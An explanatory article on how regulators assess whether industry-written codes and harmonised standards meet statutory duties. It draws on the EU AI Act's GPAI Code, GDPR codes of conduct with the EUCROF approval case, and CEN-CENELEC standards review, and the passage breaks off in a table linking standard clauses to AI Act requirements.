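# How regulators judge whether an industry-written code satisfies a statutory duty

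## What does it mean for a code to satisfy a legal duty?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places special duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform many different tasks. *Article 55*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the provision, lists four. A developer must evaluate its model by state-of-the-art methods, "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. Systemic risk is, roughly, large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. Article 55 does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable.

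The detail is in a separate document, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the GPAI Code), which the European Commission, the EU's executive, published on 10 July 2025. The code's safety chapter, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, requires a company that signs to write a framework for managing systemic risk, justify its criteria for accepting a risk, and complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. The Act allows developers to rely on such a code to show that they meet Article 55. That permission makes sense only if following the code means doing what Article 55 requires, and somebody has to judge whether it does.

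Many laws set a statutory duty, often in general terms, and an industry-written code sets out how to meet it. An industry, or experts working with it, drafts the code outside the regulator. In an adequacy assessment, the regulator judges whether following the code would meet the duty.

### Why legislators leave the detail to codes

*Industry setting its own standards*, a National Law Review article about lending standards in Britain, gives the usual reasons for using a code: it is easier to update than a regulation, and its authors can go into technical detail. Both reasons apply with some force to AI. A recital in the safety chapter concedes that finding the most effective safety methods "remains an evolving challenge", and a parliament that wrote today's tests into a statute would have to amend the statute to change them.

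Another, less flattering reason is that legislators can agree that companies must mitigate systemic risk without agreeing on what that means. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the AI Act institutionalises uncertainty instead of resolving it, and turns systemic risk into a flexible yet uncertain legal category. If Carey is right, whoever drafts the code has to decide much of what the legislature left open.

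People who write a code to specify a legal duty can also narrow that duty. According to *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, a commentary on the drafting, the EU at first resisted codes of practice because it thought them too weak for its regulatory tradition. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reports that a group of members of the European Parliament accused the Commission of allowing late removals of public transparency measures and weaker risk assessment provisions in the finished GPAI Code. They said that the code narrowed the scope of the Act, and that nobody had consulted Parliament on the changes, although most AI companies had reportedly seen the full final draft. These are allegations from one side of a political argument. But if a code does narrow a duty, it changes what the law requires in practice without an amendment, because no parliament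 votes on the code.

Legislators usually keep some protection against this. Article 56(9) of the AI Act, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows the Commission to write common rules itself if a code proves inadequate. This power is of little use unless somebody first compares the code with the duty and is willing to reject the code if it falls short.

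### How much legal weight a code can carry

The weakest effect a code can have is that following it tends to indicate compliance. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) recognises some industry codes for dealings that financial law otherwise leaves unregulated, but in which people who work in finance must still observe "proper standards of market conduct". In its enforcement guidance, as it stood in February 2025, the FCA accepted that behaviour in line with a recognised code "will tend to indicate compliance". On its *Recognised industry codes* page, it uses "generally indicate" instead, and adds that the codes are not mandatory and that there may be other ways to comply. In a policy statement on the scheme, the FCA wrote that individuals could "take comfort" from following a recognised code. To discipline a trader, the FCA must show that the trader's conduct fell below proper standards.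 Traders can offer their adherence to the code as evidence, but the FCA can answer that following it was not enough on the facts of the case. Ignoring the code does not in itself break a rule.

A code carries more weight when the law names it as a way to demonstrate compliance, as it does with the GPAI Code. The developer must show that it complies with the law and can do so by showing that it follows the code, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

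Under Article 55(2), a company that does not adhere to the code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. In practice, it must show both that its own method would meet the duty if followed and that it follows that method. A company that adheres to the code can largely skip showing that the method is adequate, because the Commission has already accepted the code's method for everyone. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the developer xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it can use the code for systemic risk but must find alternative means for its transparency and copyright duties.

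The strongest effect is a presumption of conformity, which EU law attaches to harmonised standards, the technical standards that European standards bodies draft at the Commission's request. Under *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), the Commission publishes a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal if the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover. A company then has to prove only that it met the standard. The presumption is rebuttable, but an authority that disagrees has to prove the breach. The presumption also holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those obligations", in the wording of the European Commission's *Article 53*, the Act's parallel provision for all general-purpose models. A company that meets a cybersecurity standard is therefore not presumed to meet its incident-reporting duties.

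"General validity" is hard to place on this scale. The phrase comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Under *Article 40 Codes of conduct*, the Commission may decide that a code the authorities have already approved has general validity within the Union. The one consequence stated in the article is that companies outside the GDPR's reach can then make binding commitments to follow the code, as a safeguard for personal data sent abroad.

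The AI Act of 2024 took over the phrase "general validity" without explaining it. Some lawyers thought general validity gave a code its legal effect, so that adhering to a code without it did not demonstrate compliance. Others thought it made the code the only acceptable way to comply, even for companies that had never signed. The second reading is hard to reconcile with recital 117 of the 2024 text (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), which allows developers to use alternative adequate means if they "choose not to rely on" codes or standards.

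For AI the dispute is now mostly of historical interest. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, removed the Commission's power to approve codes in this way. According to its recital 41, formal approval is not strictly necessary because codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and grant no presumption of conformity. Developers should be able to rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. Articles 53 and 55 still mention an "approved" code, and the recital refers to Article 54(2), which concerns companies' authorised representatives, where it presumably means Article 55(2). In data protection law, codes can still be given general validity.

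### Coverage, sufficiency and verifiability

Whatever weight a code carries, the official who assesses it needs to judge its coverage, sufficiency and verifiability. A code has full coverage if every element of the duty has a matching provision. A provision is sufficient if a firm that follows it would meet that element of the duty, and verifiable if an outsider can establish that the firm has followed it. A gap analysis compares the code with the duty, element by element, and records what is missing, weak or uncheckable.

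Suppose a statute requires manufacturers to test their products for dangers to users, and a trade association submits a code with the clause "The firm shall test its product appropriately." An official who lists the statute's elements in one column and the code's provisions in another can put this clause next to the duty to test, so the code passes on coverage.

Suppose one manufacturer asks an employee to switch the product on, sees no smoke, and concludes in good faith that this was an appropriate test. The manufacturer has followed the clause as it understands it, but users are no safer, so the clause fails on sufficiency. It also fails on verifiability, because it names no tests or pass mark and does not require the firm to keep records. An inspector who visits a year later may well think the testing was poor but cannot establish that the firm broke the code.

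The trade association could object that switching a product on is plainly not appropriate testing, so the manufacturer broke the clause, and that any firm that tested appropriately would meet the statute. This is true, but only because "appropriately" here means "as the statute requires", so firms can't learn from the code what testing they must do. Data protection authorities have encountered this problem. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis, summarising draft guidelines that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) issued in February 2019, said the most important point was that a code should not merely restate the GDPR.

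A stricter clause might read: "Before each release the firm shall run the twelve tests in the annex, shall not release a product that fails any of them, and shall keep the results for five years." An inspector could check compliance in an afternoon. Whether the clause is sufficient depends entirely on the twelve tests. If they covered only the colour of the paint, a firm could comply fully without making its products any safer. A lawyer cannot judge the tests from the text alone, because that requires knowing how such products injure people.

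However, a list of twelve tests goes out of date, and a firm that invents a better thirteenth gets no credit for it, whereas the word "appropriately" can cover new tests without an amendment to the code. Ease of updating is one of the main reasons for having codes, so an open-textured word in a code is not always a drafting failure. The assessor has to check what else in the code gives the word content, such as a duty on firms to record their reasons for choosing a test and show them to the regulator.

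Legislators rarely use these three terms, but the statutes express the same ideas. Under Article 40 of the GDPR, an authority approves a code if it finds "sufficient appropriate safeguards", and the code must contain mechanisms that let an outside body monitor the firms that adopt it. In *EDPB Codes of Conduct Guidelines* (2019), a response to the same EDPB draft, SCOPE Europe welcomed a criterion that a code be "unambiguous, concrete, attainable and enforceable", which mostly concerns verifiability.

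The AI Act is less consistent. The Future of Life Institute reproduces the wording that the Digital Omnibus introduced in July 2026. For codes on labelling AI-generated content, the Commission must assess whether adherence "is adequate to ensure compliance", which tests sufficiency. For codes on general-purpose models, it must assess whether they "cover the obligations", which, taken literally, tests only coverage. The same paragraph then requires the Commission to publish its assessment of the codes' "adequacy". That word suggests that the legislators wanted more than coverage, but they did not define it.

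### Judging a code and judging a firm

To assess a code's adequacy, the regulator asks whether a firm that did everything in the code would meet the statutory duty. It makes this assessment once, in advance and largely on paper. It judges separately whether a real firm has complied, case by case and on evidence about that firm. The GDPR also separates the two, with Article 40 governing approval of the code and Article 41 providing for an accredited monitoring body that checks whether firms follow it. The monitoring body can suspend or exclude firms that do not, while the authority keeps its own powers over all of them.

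People easily confuse the two judgments, particularly when a company announces that it has signed a code which the regulator finds adequate. By signing, the company promises to follow the code, but whether it does is a question of fact. Under a code with the GPAI Code's status, even a company that follows the code fully may turn out to have breached the Act.

Wrongly accepting a code can also do wider damage than wrongly clearing one firm, because every firm that relies on the code may fall short in the same way at the same time, and each can reply that it did what the regulator had accepted. Acceptance given once and in advance should therefore not be permanent. The amended Article 56(6) also obliges the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, to monitor regularly whether codes achieve their objectives. Harm caused by firms that followed a code faithfully is much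 stronger evidence about the code's quality than one firm's breach of it.

The assessor should also know who wrote the code. Trade associations and similar bodies prepare GDPR codes. FX News Group's *UK regulator warns firms about certain last look practices* describes two FCA-recognised codes, for foreign exchange and precious metals, as written and owned by the industry. Harmonised standards must by law be "market-driven" and based on consensus. By contrast, the chairs of the GPAI Code's safety chapter describe themselves as independent AI experts whom the Commission appointed to lead the drafting, with several rounds of comment from AI companies, civil society and other experts.

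The legal test is the same whoever wrote the code, but the likely faults differ. Industry authors know best what is feasible and what tends to go wrong, but every demanding clause adds to their costs. An assessor should therefore look hardest for missing elements and vague words like "appropriately". Independent experts do not bear those costs, but they may misjudge what companies can do. Because the code is voluntary, they also need companies to sign it, so companies can still put pressure on them late in the drafting.

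Expert drafting raises another problem when the regulator arranges it, because the regulator must then judge a code it helped produce. The Commission appointed the chairs of the GPAI Code, its AI Office ran the process, and the Commission then had to decide whether the result was adequate. When a data protection authority refuses a trade association's draft, the association has to revise it, but if the Commission had refused the GPAI Code, it would have been announcing the failure of its own project weeks before the duties took effect on 2 August 2025. The main outside check in Article 56(6) is the AI Board's opinion, which the Commission must take "utmost account" of but need not follow.

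## How do data protection authorities approve codes of conduct?

Under the GDPR, an association writes the code and a national data protection authority reviews it. These roles are more separate than they were for the GPAI Code, which the Commission helped to produce and then had to judge. If a code applies in more than one EU country, the EDPB, where the national authorities sit together, gives an opinion before the authority approves it. Articles 40 and 41 of the GDPR outline this procedure. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2019 on Codes of Conduct and Monitoring Bodies under Regulation 2016/679* (2019) set out the criteria, the evidence and many of the deadlines.

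### Submitting a code

Under *Article 40 Codes of conduct*, only associations and other bodies that represent "categories of controllers or processors" may prepare a code, so a single company can't submit its own compliance manual for approval. A controller is an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. The EDPB accepts academic organisations and interest groups as well as trade associations, but the applicant has to show that it understands its members' needs. It can do this by pointing to the share of the sector it represents or its experience with the relevant kind of processing.

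An association submits a code for one country to that country's authority. If the code covers more than one country, the association has some choice of authority. The EDPB suggests considering where most of the processing happens, where most of the affected people are, where the association or the monitoring body has its headquarters, and which authority has already worked on the subject. These factors aren't binding, and an authority may not reject a code because the association ignored them. An association can therefore pick the authority it expects to be friendliest, although other authorities get involved later, which limits the advantage.

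The authority first checks whether the submission is fit to review. The association must supply an explanatory statement, define the processing and the countries that the code covers, propose a way to monitor compliance, and confirm that the code complies with national law. A cross-border code must also be in English. The association has to describe whom it consulted, including, where feasible, the people whose data its members process. If it consulted none of them, it has to explain why. The association's consultation matters because the guidelines do not require the authority to hold its own public consultation.

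If the file fails this check, the authority gives its reasons in writing and the procedure ends. The association can start again with a new submission.

### From review to approval

For a national code, the authority assesses the content within a "reasonable period", unless national law sets a deadline. It then either approves, registers and publishes the code or refuses it and gives reasons.

For a cross-border code, the lead authority notifies all the others and invites up to two of them to act as co-reviewers. Authorities have ten working days to volunteer, and the co-reviewers have thirty days to comment. If the lead authority then intends to approve the code, it circulates a draft approval to the authorities concerned, which have another thirty days to respond. The draft then goes to the EDPB, which has eight weeks from the day its chair declares the file complete, or fourteen if the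 case is complex. The lead authority has two weeks to reply to the EDPB's opinion. These periods add up to nearly five months, or about six with the extension, not counting the lead authority's own review.

The lead authority may depart from the EDPB's opinion but must give reasons. The disagreement then goes to a dispute procedure in which the EDPB can make a binding decision, a power the AI Board does not have over the Commission.

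However, the EDPB sees only the codes that a lead authority wants to approve. If the authority refuses a code, the process ends there. The EDPB's opinion therefore guards against an authority that is too lenient, but it doesn't help an association whose authority is unreasonably strict. The association also can't apply in a neighbouring country without the refusal being known, because the authority that refused has to tell the other authorities concerned why. The registers include only approved codes, so the public has little information about why codes fail.

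After a favourable opinion, the Commission may give the code general validity. Companies outside the GDPR's reach can use a code to receive personal data from Europe only if it has this status. The final version of the EDPB's Guidelines 04/2021 on such transfers, adopted in February 2022, includes what JD Supra calls an exhaustive checklist of what a transfer code must contain.

The EDPB also tries to stop the review from turning into a negotiation. Associations should talk to the authority before they submit. Once the review begins, contact is mainly for clarification, and the association should not keep sending amendments. The authority may still recommend changes, sometimes many, as in the EUCROF case below.

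### The approval criteria

An association must show that its code meets a particular need, makes the GDPR easier to apply, specifies how the GDPR applies, provides sufficient safeguards and includes effective monitoring.

The association demonstrates a need by identifying a data protection problem in its sector and explaining why the code's solution would benefit the public as well as its members. In one of the EDPB's examples, the credit-checking sector might want rules that keep its databases accurate and limit their use to protecting credit. The association can use research on the problem or a summary of the consultation as evidence.

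To decide whether a code facilitates the application of the law, an authority judges how well the code fits its sector, mostly from its text. The authority looks for definitions in the sector's own terms, a focus on the topics that matter there, and obligations proportionate to the risks. A code on direct marketing might include examples of acceptable terms and conditions.

A code of conduct must do more than restate the law. According to the EDPB, the unsuccessful drafts that associations submitted to its predecessor regularly did no more than that, although the predecessor had required codes to have "added value" as early as 1998. People long disagreed about how much a code had to add. SCOPE Europe's *5th Anniversary GDPR Developing Codes of Conduct and Monitoring at scale* recalls that some thought a code had to go significantly beyond the legal requirements, and argues that under the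 GDPR it is enough to spell out the existing requirements for a sector. SCOPE Europe earns money by monitoring codes and so benefits from a lower bar, but its reading is sound. Article 40 describes codes as a means of "specifying the application" of the GDPR, and the EDPB accepts distinct rules for a particular field as a way to add value.

A code's rules have to be "unambiguous, concrete, attainable and enforceable (testable)". A clause in a recruiters' code that says "Members shall delete applicants' data when they no longer need it" only restates the GDPR's own rule. A better clause would be "Members shall delete a rejected applicant's file six months after the rejection and log the deletion." It is unambiguous, because any two recruiters would delete the same file on the same day. It is concrete, because it names the file and the act. It is attainable, because a firm with three employees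 could do it, and testable, because a monitor could compare the log with the list of rejections. Whether six months is the right period is a separate question about the code's safeguards.

The demand for attainable rules can conflict with the demand for strong ones. The EDPB wants standards that are realistic "for all their members", so an association with both large and tiny firms may set weaker requirements to suit its least capable member. The GDPR limits the harm because it binds every member regardless of the code. The authority still has to notice when attainability is being used to justify a rule that falls short of the law.

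The statute itself requires sufficient safeguards, but the guidelines offer less help with this test than with the others. The association must provide "clear evidence" that its safeguards reduce the risks to people. The EDPB expects more from codes on children's data, health data, profiling or systematic monitoring, and suggests that associations consult more widely on them. But it sets no threshold of acceptable risk and lists no measures that would always be enough. Two competent authorities could therefore disagree about the same safeguards, which is one reason to involve co-reviewers.

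To meet the monitoring criterion, the association has to propose measures such as regular audits, a complaints procedure and concrete sanctions, and explain why they would work.

A code can meet these criteria without covering the whole GDPR. A charity association may write a code only about fair and transparent processing, or a broader one that runs from the legal basis for collecting data to the notification of breaches, so coverage is relative to the scope the association chose. To prevent misunderstanding, the EDPB says a narrow code must make clear to the public that a firm following it does not necessarily comply with the rest of the GDPR.

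### Why a private-sector code needs a monitoring body

The EDPB interprets the GDPR as making monitoring mandatory, so a code for private organisations cannot be approved unless it identifies a monitoring body and an authority accredits that body. The GDPR's own wording is less clear. Under Article 41, an accredited body "may" monitor compliance with a code, but Article 40 requires every code to contain mechanisms that let this body carry out "mandatory monitoring".

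A code needs a monitor because an authority does not have the staff to visit every firm that adopts it. Without a monitor, a firm could advertise its adherence to an approved code while nobody checked whether it had changed anything.

The monitoring body can be an outside organisation or part of the association that owns the code. In either case it must be independent of the association and of the firms it checks. The authority looks at how the body is funded, who appoints its staff and how it makes decisions. A body inside the association needs separate staff and management, and the association must not be able to punish it for its findings. If someone who helped write the code will also monitor it, the body must show how it handles the conflict of interest.

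The monitoring body needs expertise in both data protection law and the sector, plus practical experience in work such as auditing. It must vet firms before they join the code and check them afterwards, for example through unannounced audits, annual inspections or questionnaires. It needs enough staff for the number of members and the risk of their activities. It must publish its decisions and run a complaints procedure that the public can find and use.

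When a member breaks the code, the monitoring body must act immediately. Its sanctions can range from compulsory training or a warning to suspension and exclusion, and it must report its actions and reasons to the authority. It must also be possible to fine the monitoring body itself. An authority must withdraw accreditation from a body that no longer meets the conditions. However, the EDPB advises giving the body a chance to fix the problem first where possible, because a code that loses its only monitor may have to be suspended or withdrawn.

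Public authorities are exempt from the requirement for an accredited monitoring body. Germany's code for notaries has none because notaries there count as public bodies, according to an older copy of the EDPB's register. Such codes still need an effective way to check compliance, which could be an existing public audit that the authority extends to cover the code.

### The EUCROF decision

A drug company testing a medicine can hire a contract research organisation (CRO) to run parts of the study. The European CRO Federation, EUCROF, wrote a code for these firms. It covers them only as processors, which handle patients' data on the instructions of the study's sponsor. EUCROF is based in the Netherlands but submitted the code to the French authority, the CNIL, because many CROs operate nearby and the CNIL has long experience with health data. According to the code, EUCROF had more than 360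 affiliated companies in 25 countries, over 300 of them small or medium-sized.

The CNIL, France's data protection authority, reviewed the code, was ready to approve it, and sent its draft decision to the EDPB in February 2024. The EDPB's *Opinion 12/2024 on the draft decision of the French Supervisory Authority* (2024) still contains sixteen recommendations for changes. Some are trivial, such as adding a missing reference to a footnote, but others concern real gaps in the code.

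The most instructive objection concerned security. Article 32 of the GDPR requires technical and organisational measures to protect personal data, and the code relied mainly on an information security management system modelled on ISO 27001, a widely used international standard. The EDPB objected that such a system protects the organisation that runs it, whereas Article 32 is about the people whose data the organisation holds. A CRO could guard its servers and trade secrets very well and still neglect what a leak would do to a patient. In a gap analysis, the clause would pass on coverage because it addresses security. It fails on sufficiency, but a reviewer can see this only by asking whom the standard is meant to protect.

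The remedy was weaker than the criticism. The EDPB recommended that the code state that referring to such a system "is not enough" for compliance with Article 32, but it did not ask EUCROF to specify which further measures would be enough. A CRO therefore cannot tell from the amended clause what else it must do.

The EDPB was more exacting about pseudonymisation, which replaces a patient's name with a code so that nobody can identify the patient without separate information. Under the draft, CROs could handle data that identified patients directly if the sponsor instructed them to and the service required it. The EDPB wanted the code of conduct to specify when a CRO may see a patient's identity and which safeguards then apply. The draft also called for patient codes with "no easily recognisable pattern", which left each firm to decide how recognisable a pattern could be. The EDPB recommended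 deleting "easily" and making it clear that a CRO must assess the risk of identification and choose its technique accordingly.

Elsewhere the draft got the law wrong. It told CROs to delete or anonymise data for which they could find no purpose, but Article 28 requires a processor to delete or return the data when the service ends, unless the law requires it to keep them. The draft also described the automatic treatment of medical images as "anonymisation", while the EDPB understood it to be pseudonymisation. This matters because the GDPR does not apply to truly anonymous data. The section on integrity and confidentiality did not cover firms that provide physical hosting, and the EDPB recommended that it should.

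The other important changes concern how compliance is verified. CROs could join the code either by submitting a declaration with supporting documents or by undergoing a third-party assessment with an on-site audit. The EDPB thought that filling in a checklist "should not be enough" for the declaration. It recommended that applicants document in detail how they comply with every provision, and that the monitoring body have the power to ask for more.

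That monitoring body is a supervisory committee inside EUCROF and is not a legal entity. The draft made EUCROF fully liable for the committee's failures, which conflicted with the CNIL's rule that a monitoring body answers to the authority for its own decisions. The EDPB recommended that EUCROF ensure the committee remains responsible to the authority. It did not require EUCROF to turn the committee into a legal entity, so it is not obvious how anyone would fine the committee. The draft also allowed the committee to elect two CRO representatives as its chair and vice-chair, and the EDPB recommended a rule against that.

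The EDPB checked the code's text carefully against the law and caught important problems, but it examined much less thoroughly whether the code would protect patients. It found the safeguards sufficient and gave two examples, the code's use of GDPR terminology and its complaints procedure. The complaints procedure is a safeguard, but using the same terms as the GDPR does not protect anyone. The EDPB cited no records of data breaches at CROs, no audits and no trial of the code in a working firm. Its method can find contradictions between a code and the law, but would probably miss a rule that looks sound on paper and does not work in a hospital.

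The CNIL approved the code on 12 September 2024, as EUCROF announced. The EDPB had pointed out that, even once approved, the code could not operate until its monitoring body was accredited. This is hard to reconcile with the EDPB's own guidelines, which make accreditation a condition of approval.

### The EU Cloud and CISPE codes

Two older cross-border codes, both from 2021, are for cloud computing companies and differ from EUCROF's most visibly in who monitors compliance. The Belgian authority was responsible for the EU Cloud code, and the register on the EDPB's *Codes of conduct* page lists SCOPE Europe as both its owner and its monitoring body. The CNIL handled the code of CISPE, an association of cloud infrastructure providers. That code has three outside monitors: EY CertifyPoint, the French national metrology laboratory LNE and the Italian arm of the inspection company Bureau Veritas.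 The CNIL accredited them one after another between June and October 2021.

The CNIL has accepted both outside auditors and an internal committee. CISPE's arrangement looks the most independent, since an auditor with other business has less reason to protect the code's reputation than the organisation that owns it. But an outside auditor may hesitate to lose a paying client, which is why the guidelines direct authorities to examine a monitor's funding as well as its organisational position. The EU Cloud arrangement depends more on the internal separation of staff and management that the EDPB requires.

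### How many codes, and at what cost

Counts of approved codes vary. The European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) gives two EU-wide codes and six national ones. The national count was too low even then, since the EDPB's register lists more than six national codes dated before mid-2024. A map in the CNIL's *GDPR codes of conduct* (2026) shows 21 codes as of April 2026 but omits several Austrian ones. The newest copy of the register, on the EDPB's Estonian-language page *Käitumisjuhendid*, has 41 entries, but some are national requirements for accrediting monitoring bodies, and at least one code appears twice. The register contains at least 28 different codes, of which only EU Cloud, CISPE and EUCROF are cross-border.

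This is a small number for a law that has applied since May 2018. In April 2019 the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE complained in its *Response to public consultation on draft EDPB Guidelines on codes of conduct* (2019) that no EU-wide code existed and that purely national codes fragmented the market. Three cross-border codes have followed, but much of that complaint still holds.

Nobody publishes systematic figures on how long approval takes. In the EUCROF case, a little over seven months passed between the CNIL's submission to the EDPB and the final approval. That excludes drafting and the CNIL's own review. The EDPB took five weeks to declare the file complete and then used all fourteen weeks of its extended deadline. The CNIL took another twelve weeks. Preparations at national level have also been slow. An authority needs requirements for monitoring bodies before it can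 accredit any, and the EDPB issued an opinion on Sweden's draft requirements in 2023, five years after the GDPR began to apply.

Businesses told the Commission that long approvals, authorities that did not engage with them, and burdensome requirements, above all the need to set up a monitoring body, were hindering codes. The advertising association IAB Europe (2024) asked for simpler drafting and for authorities to take an active part in it. It had a stake in the matter, since it also wanted recognition of its own consent framework as a cross-border code. But the Commission largely agreed with the critics. It called for more transparency and clear timelines. In a passage that the EU Cloud CoC's *Echoes of Synergy* reproduces, it also called for authorities to collaborate with the associations that develop codes.

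The EDPB's guidelines partly address cost by letting associations use an internal monitoring body, whose resources need only be proportionate to the size of the membership and the risk of the processing. Yet the EUCROF opinion shows why costs tend to rise during a review. The declaration offered hundreds of small firms a cheap way to join the code, but the EDPB made it more expensive because a checklist would have given the monitoring body too little information. Anyone proposing a lighter regime needs to specify which of these checks the public can do without.

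At the EDPB's *88th Plenary meeting* (2023), data protection authorities stressed that they needed enough resources for the work ahead. They were speaking of data protection in general, but a cross-border code can take up the time of three national authorities before it reaches the EDPB.

The request for closer engagement is harder to grant in full. An authority that helps to draft a code can prevent mistakes early and save the association time on a text that would fail, but it would then be reviewing its own advice. The EDPB has adopted a procedure for informal "Codes of Conduct sessions", and its guidelines allow talks before submission but restrict them afterwards. This gives associations a chance to find out what an authority will object to while the authority is still free to refuse the code.

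## How does the European Commission decide which technical standards count as proof of compliance?

European Commission officials attend the meetings at which experts write harmonised standards, and the Commission later decides whether each standard is good enough to cite in the EU's Official Journal. This makes the Commission much more closely involved than data protection authorities, which advise an association before it submits a code but limit their contact with it once the review begins. Citation benefits a company more than approval of a data protection code does, because following a cited standard creates a presumption of conformity with the law.

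The EU has regulated products this way since 1985, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Legislation sets the results a product must achieve, called "essential requirements", such as a machine not injuring its operator, and standards supply the technical details. The AI Act applies the same approach to high-risk AI systems, such as software that employers use to screen job applicants.

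### From request to citation

Three private organisations write harmonised standards: CEN, CENELEC (for electrical engineering) and ETSI (for telecommunications). Under *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012*, the Commission sends one or more of them a request that sets a deadline and specifies what the standard must contain. It first consults the standards organisations and the EU-funded groups that represent consumers, workers, small firms and environmental interests, and a committee of member state representatives votes on the request. The standards organisation then has one month to say whether it accepts, and it can apply for a grant to do the work.

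CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The European Commission sent its first request for standards in 2023. According to the preamble of the 2025 request that replaced it, the first request covered the key technical areas of the proposed AI law. The committee's experts therefore spent their first year or so writing standards for a law whose text was not yet final.

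Once the experts have a full draft, CEN and CENELEC put it to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment and the national standards bodies vote. The experts then revise the text, and the national bodies hold a formal vote on it. CENELEC recommends at least 50 weeks for the first draft and 18 weeks for the revision. It allows more time for the first draft so that the experts can find conflicts with the law before the enquiry.

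The regulation then requires two judgments. Under Article 10(5), the Commission and the standards organisations that wrote the standard together assess whether it complies with the request. Under Article 10(6), the Commission decides whether the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover and, if it does, must publish a reference to it "without delay". A standard could deal with every topic in the request and still contain a test too weak to meet the law.

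### How an outside consultant assesses a draft

When the Commission lacks the expertise to check a standard, it can use a harmonised standards assessment (HAS) consultant, an outside expert working under a Commission contract. CENELEC's March 2024 procedural guide, *HAS assessment process (Innovative process)*, describes how this works.

A consultant assesses the draft before the public enquiry, during it, and before the formal vote. Each assessment normally takes 35 calendar days. Before the first and third assessments, the joint management centre of CEN and CENELEC checks the draft's quality within 15 working days, and the experts then have four weeks to respond. If everyone uses all the time available, each of these two rounds takes about twelve weeks.

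The consultant's report uses a checklist that the experts must fill in first. One part lists criteria that only the standards organisations check, and another lists criteria that the Commission and its consultants also check. The consultant comments on the shared criteria, and the experts reply to each comment in the last column. CENELEC rejects drafts without a completed checklist.

The report ends in one of three verdicts. One is "compliant", which means the Commission can normally cite the standard without reservation. Another is "lack of compliance", which means it probably can't cite the standard until the experts change the text, although in some cases it could do so with a notice attached.

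A consultant may choose "conditional compliance" only if the problem with a draft lies in the dates of other standards that it makes compulsory. A draft standard for electric kettles might, for example, require a plug that meets the next edition of a plug standard, which nobody has published yet. A kettle standard with even one inadequate safety test gets "lack of compliance".

None of these verdicts binds the Commission. CENELEC's description of each one includes the condition that the Commission agrees, so the Commission can refuse a standard the consultant found compliant or cite one the consultant failed.

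During the enquiry, a bad report from the consultant does not delay the vote, but the national bodies receive it with the draft. Before the formal vote, a bad report suspends the vote. If the experts can resolve the problems within seven weeks, they may proceed to the vote without another assessment, and nobody outside the standards organisations checks the correction until the Commission decides whether to cite the standard. If the experts need longer, the consultant assesses the draft a fourth time. In exceptional cases, the experts, the consultant and the Commission meet to settle the remaining problems.

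If that fails too, CENELEC can abandon the project or remove the standard's link to the legislation, temporarily or permanently. An unlinked document can still become a European standard that companies can buy and follow, but it gives them no presumption of conformity.

The experts can also challenge a report by arguing that the consultant misread an essential requirement, interfered in the drafting or gave technical advice beyond the assessment. They cannot use a challenge to reopen the terms of the Commission's request. The contractor that supplied the consultant reviews the challenge within 21 days, so the review is not independent.

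Consultants may explain their comments at a meeting with the experts, but they may not help write the standard or build consensus. A consultant who finds a test inadequate can say why, but must leave the experts to devise a better one. This rule keeps consultants from having to judge their own work, though it adds rounds of review when the experts misunderstand a comment.

### What makes a standard fail

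The rules behind the checklist are in CENELEC's *Drafting homegrown European Standards for citation in the Official Journal*, and the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman describes several of the criteria. Four kinds of failure help explain adequacy assessments in general. A standard for kettles can illustrate the first three.

Suppose the law requires household appliances to be safe, and a draft standard for kettles deals thoroughly with electric shock but not with lids that fall open while someone is pouring. The experts who drafted it have missed a risk, although CENELEC requires a product standard that deals with safety to identify the relevant hazards and reduce the risks. To find the gap, a reviewer has to know how kettles injure people or compare the draft with a risk assessment, which the experts can submit as a supporting document. Comparing the draft with the statute won't reveal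 it, because the statute requires only that appliances be "safe" and the draft has a chapter on safety.

Suppose the experts add the sentence "The lid shall be sufficiently secure." CENELEC bans such subjective phrases and gives "sufficiently strong" as an example. A requirement needs a test that another laboratory could repeat with the same result, such as "The lid shall stay closed when the tester tilts a full kettle to 90 degrees for ten seconds." Under the Commission's criterion, the tests must also be appropriate for showing compliance with the law.

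A third draft might read: "The manufacturer shall set a maximum temperature for the handle and ensure that the handle does not exceed it." An inspector can easily verify this by looking up the manufacturer's limit, heating the kettle and measuring the handle. But the clause is insufficient because it lets the manufacturer define its own requirement. A manufacturer that sets the limit at 95 degrees can burn its customers and still conform. Under CENELEC's rules, such a clause contradicts the legislation. A harmonised standard is meant to supply the technical solution that the legislators left open, and this clause leaves that solution to the manufacturer.

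A standard can sometimes leave a value to the manufacturer. If kettles differed so much that no single limit suited them all, the standard could prescribe a method for calculating the limit from the handle's material and how long people hold it. Two engineers who applied the method to the same kettle would get the same limit, so the text would meet the Commission's criterion of leaving no room for "arbitrary choices".

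The fourth failure concerns Annex Z, the table that links clauses of a standard to the legal requirements they support. CEN labels it ZA and CENELEC labels it ZZ. The two rows below are invented, but their clause numbers come from *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management for companies that provide AI systems.

| | Legal requirement | Clause of the standard | Remarks |
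|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | AI Act, Article 17(1)(i): procedures for reporting serious incidents | 9.5 | Covered |
| Imprecise | AI Act, Article 17 | 4 to 10 | Covered |

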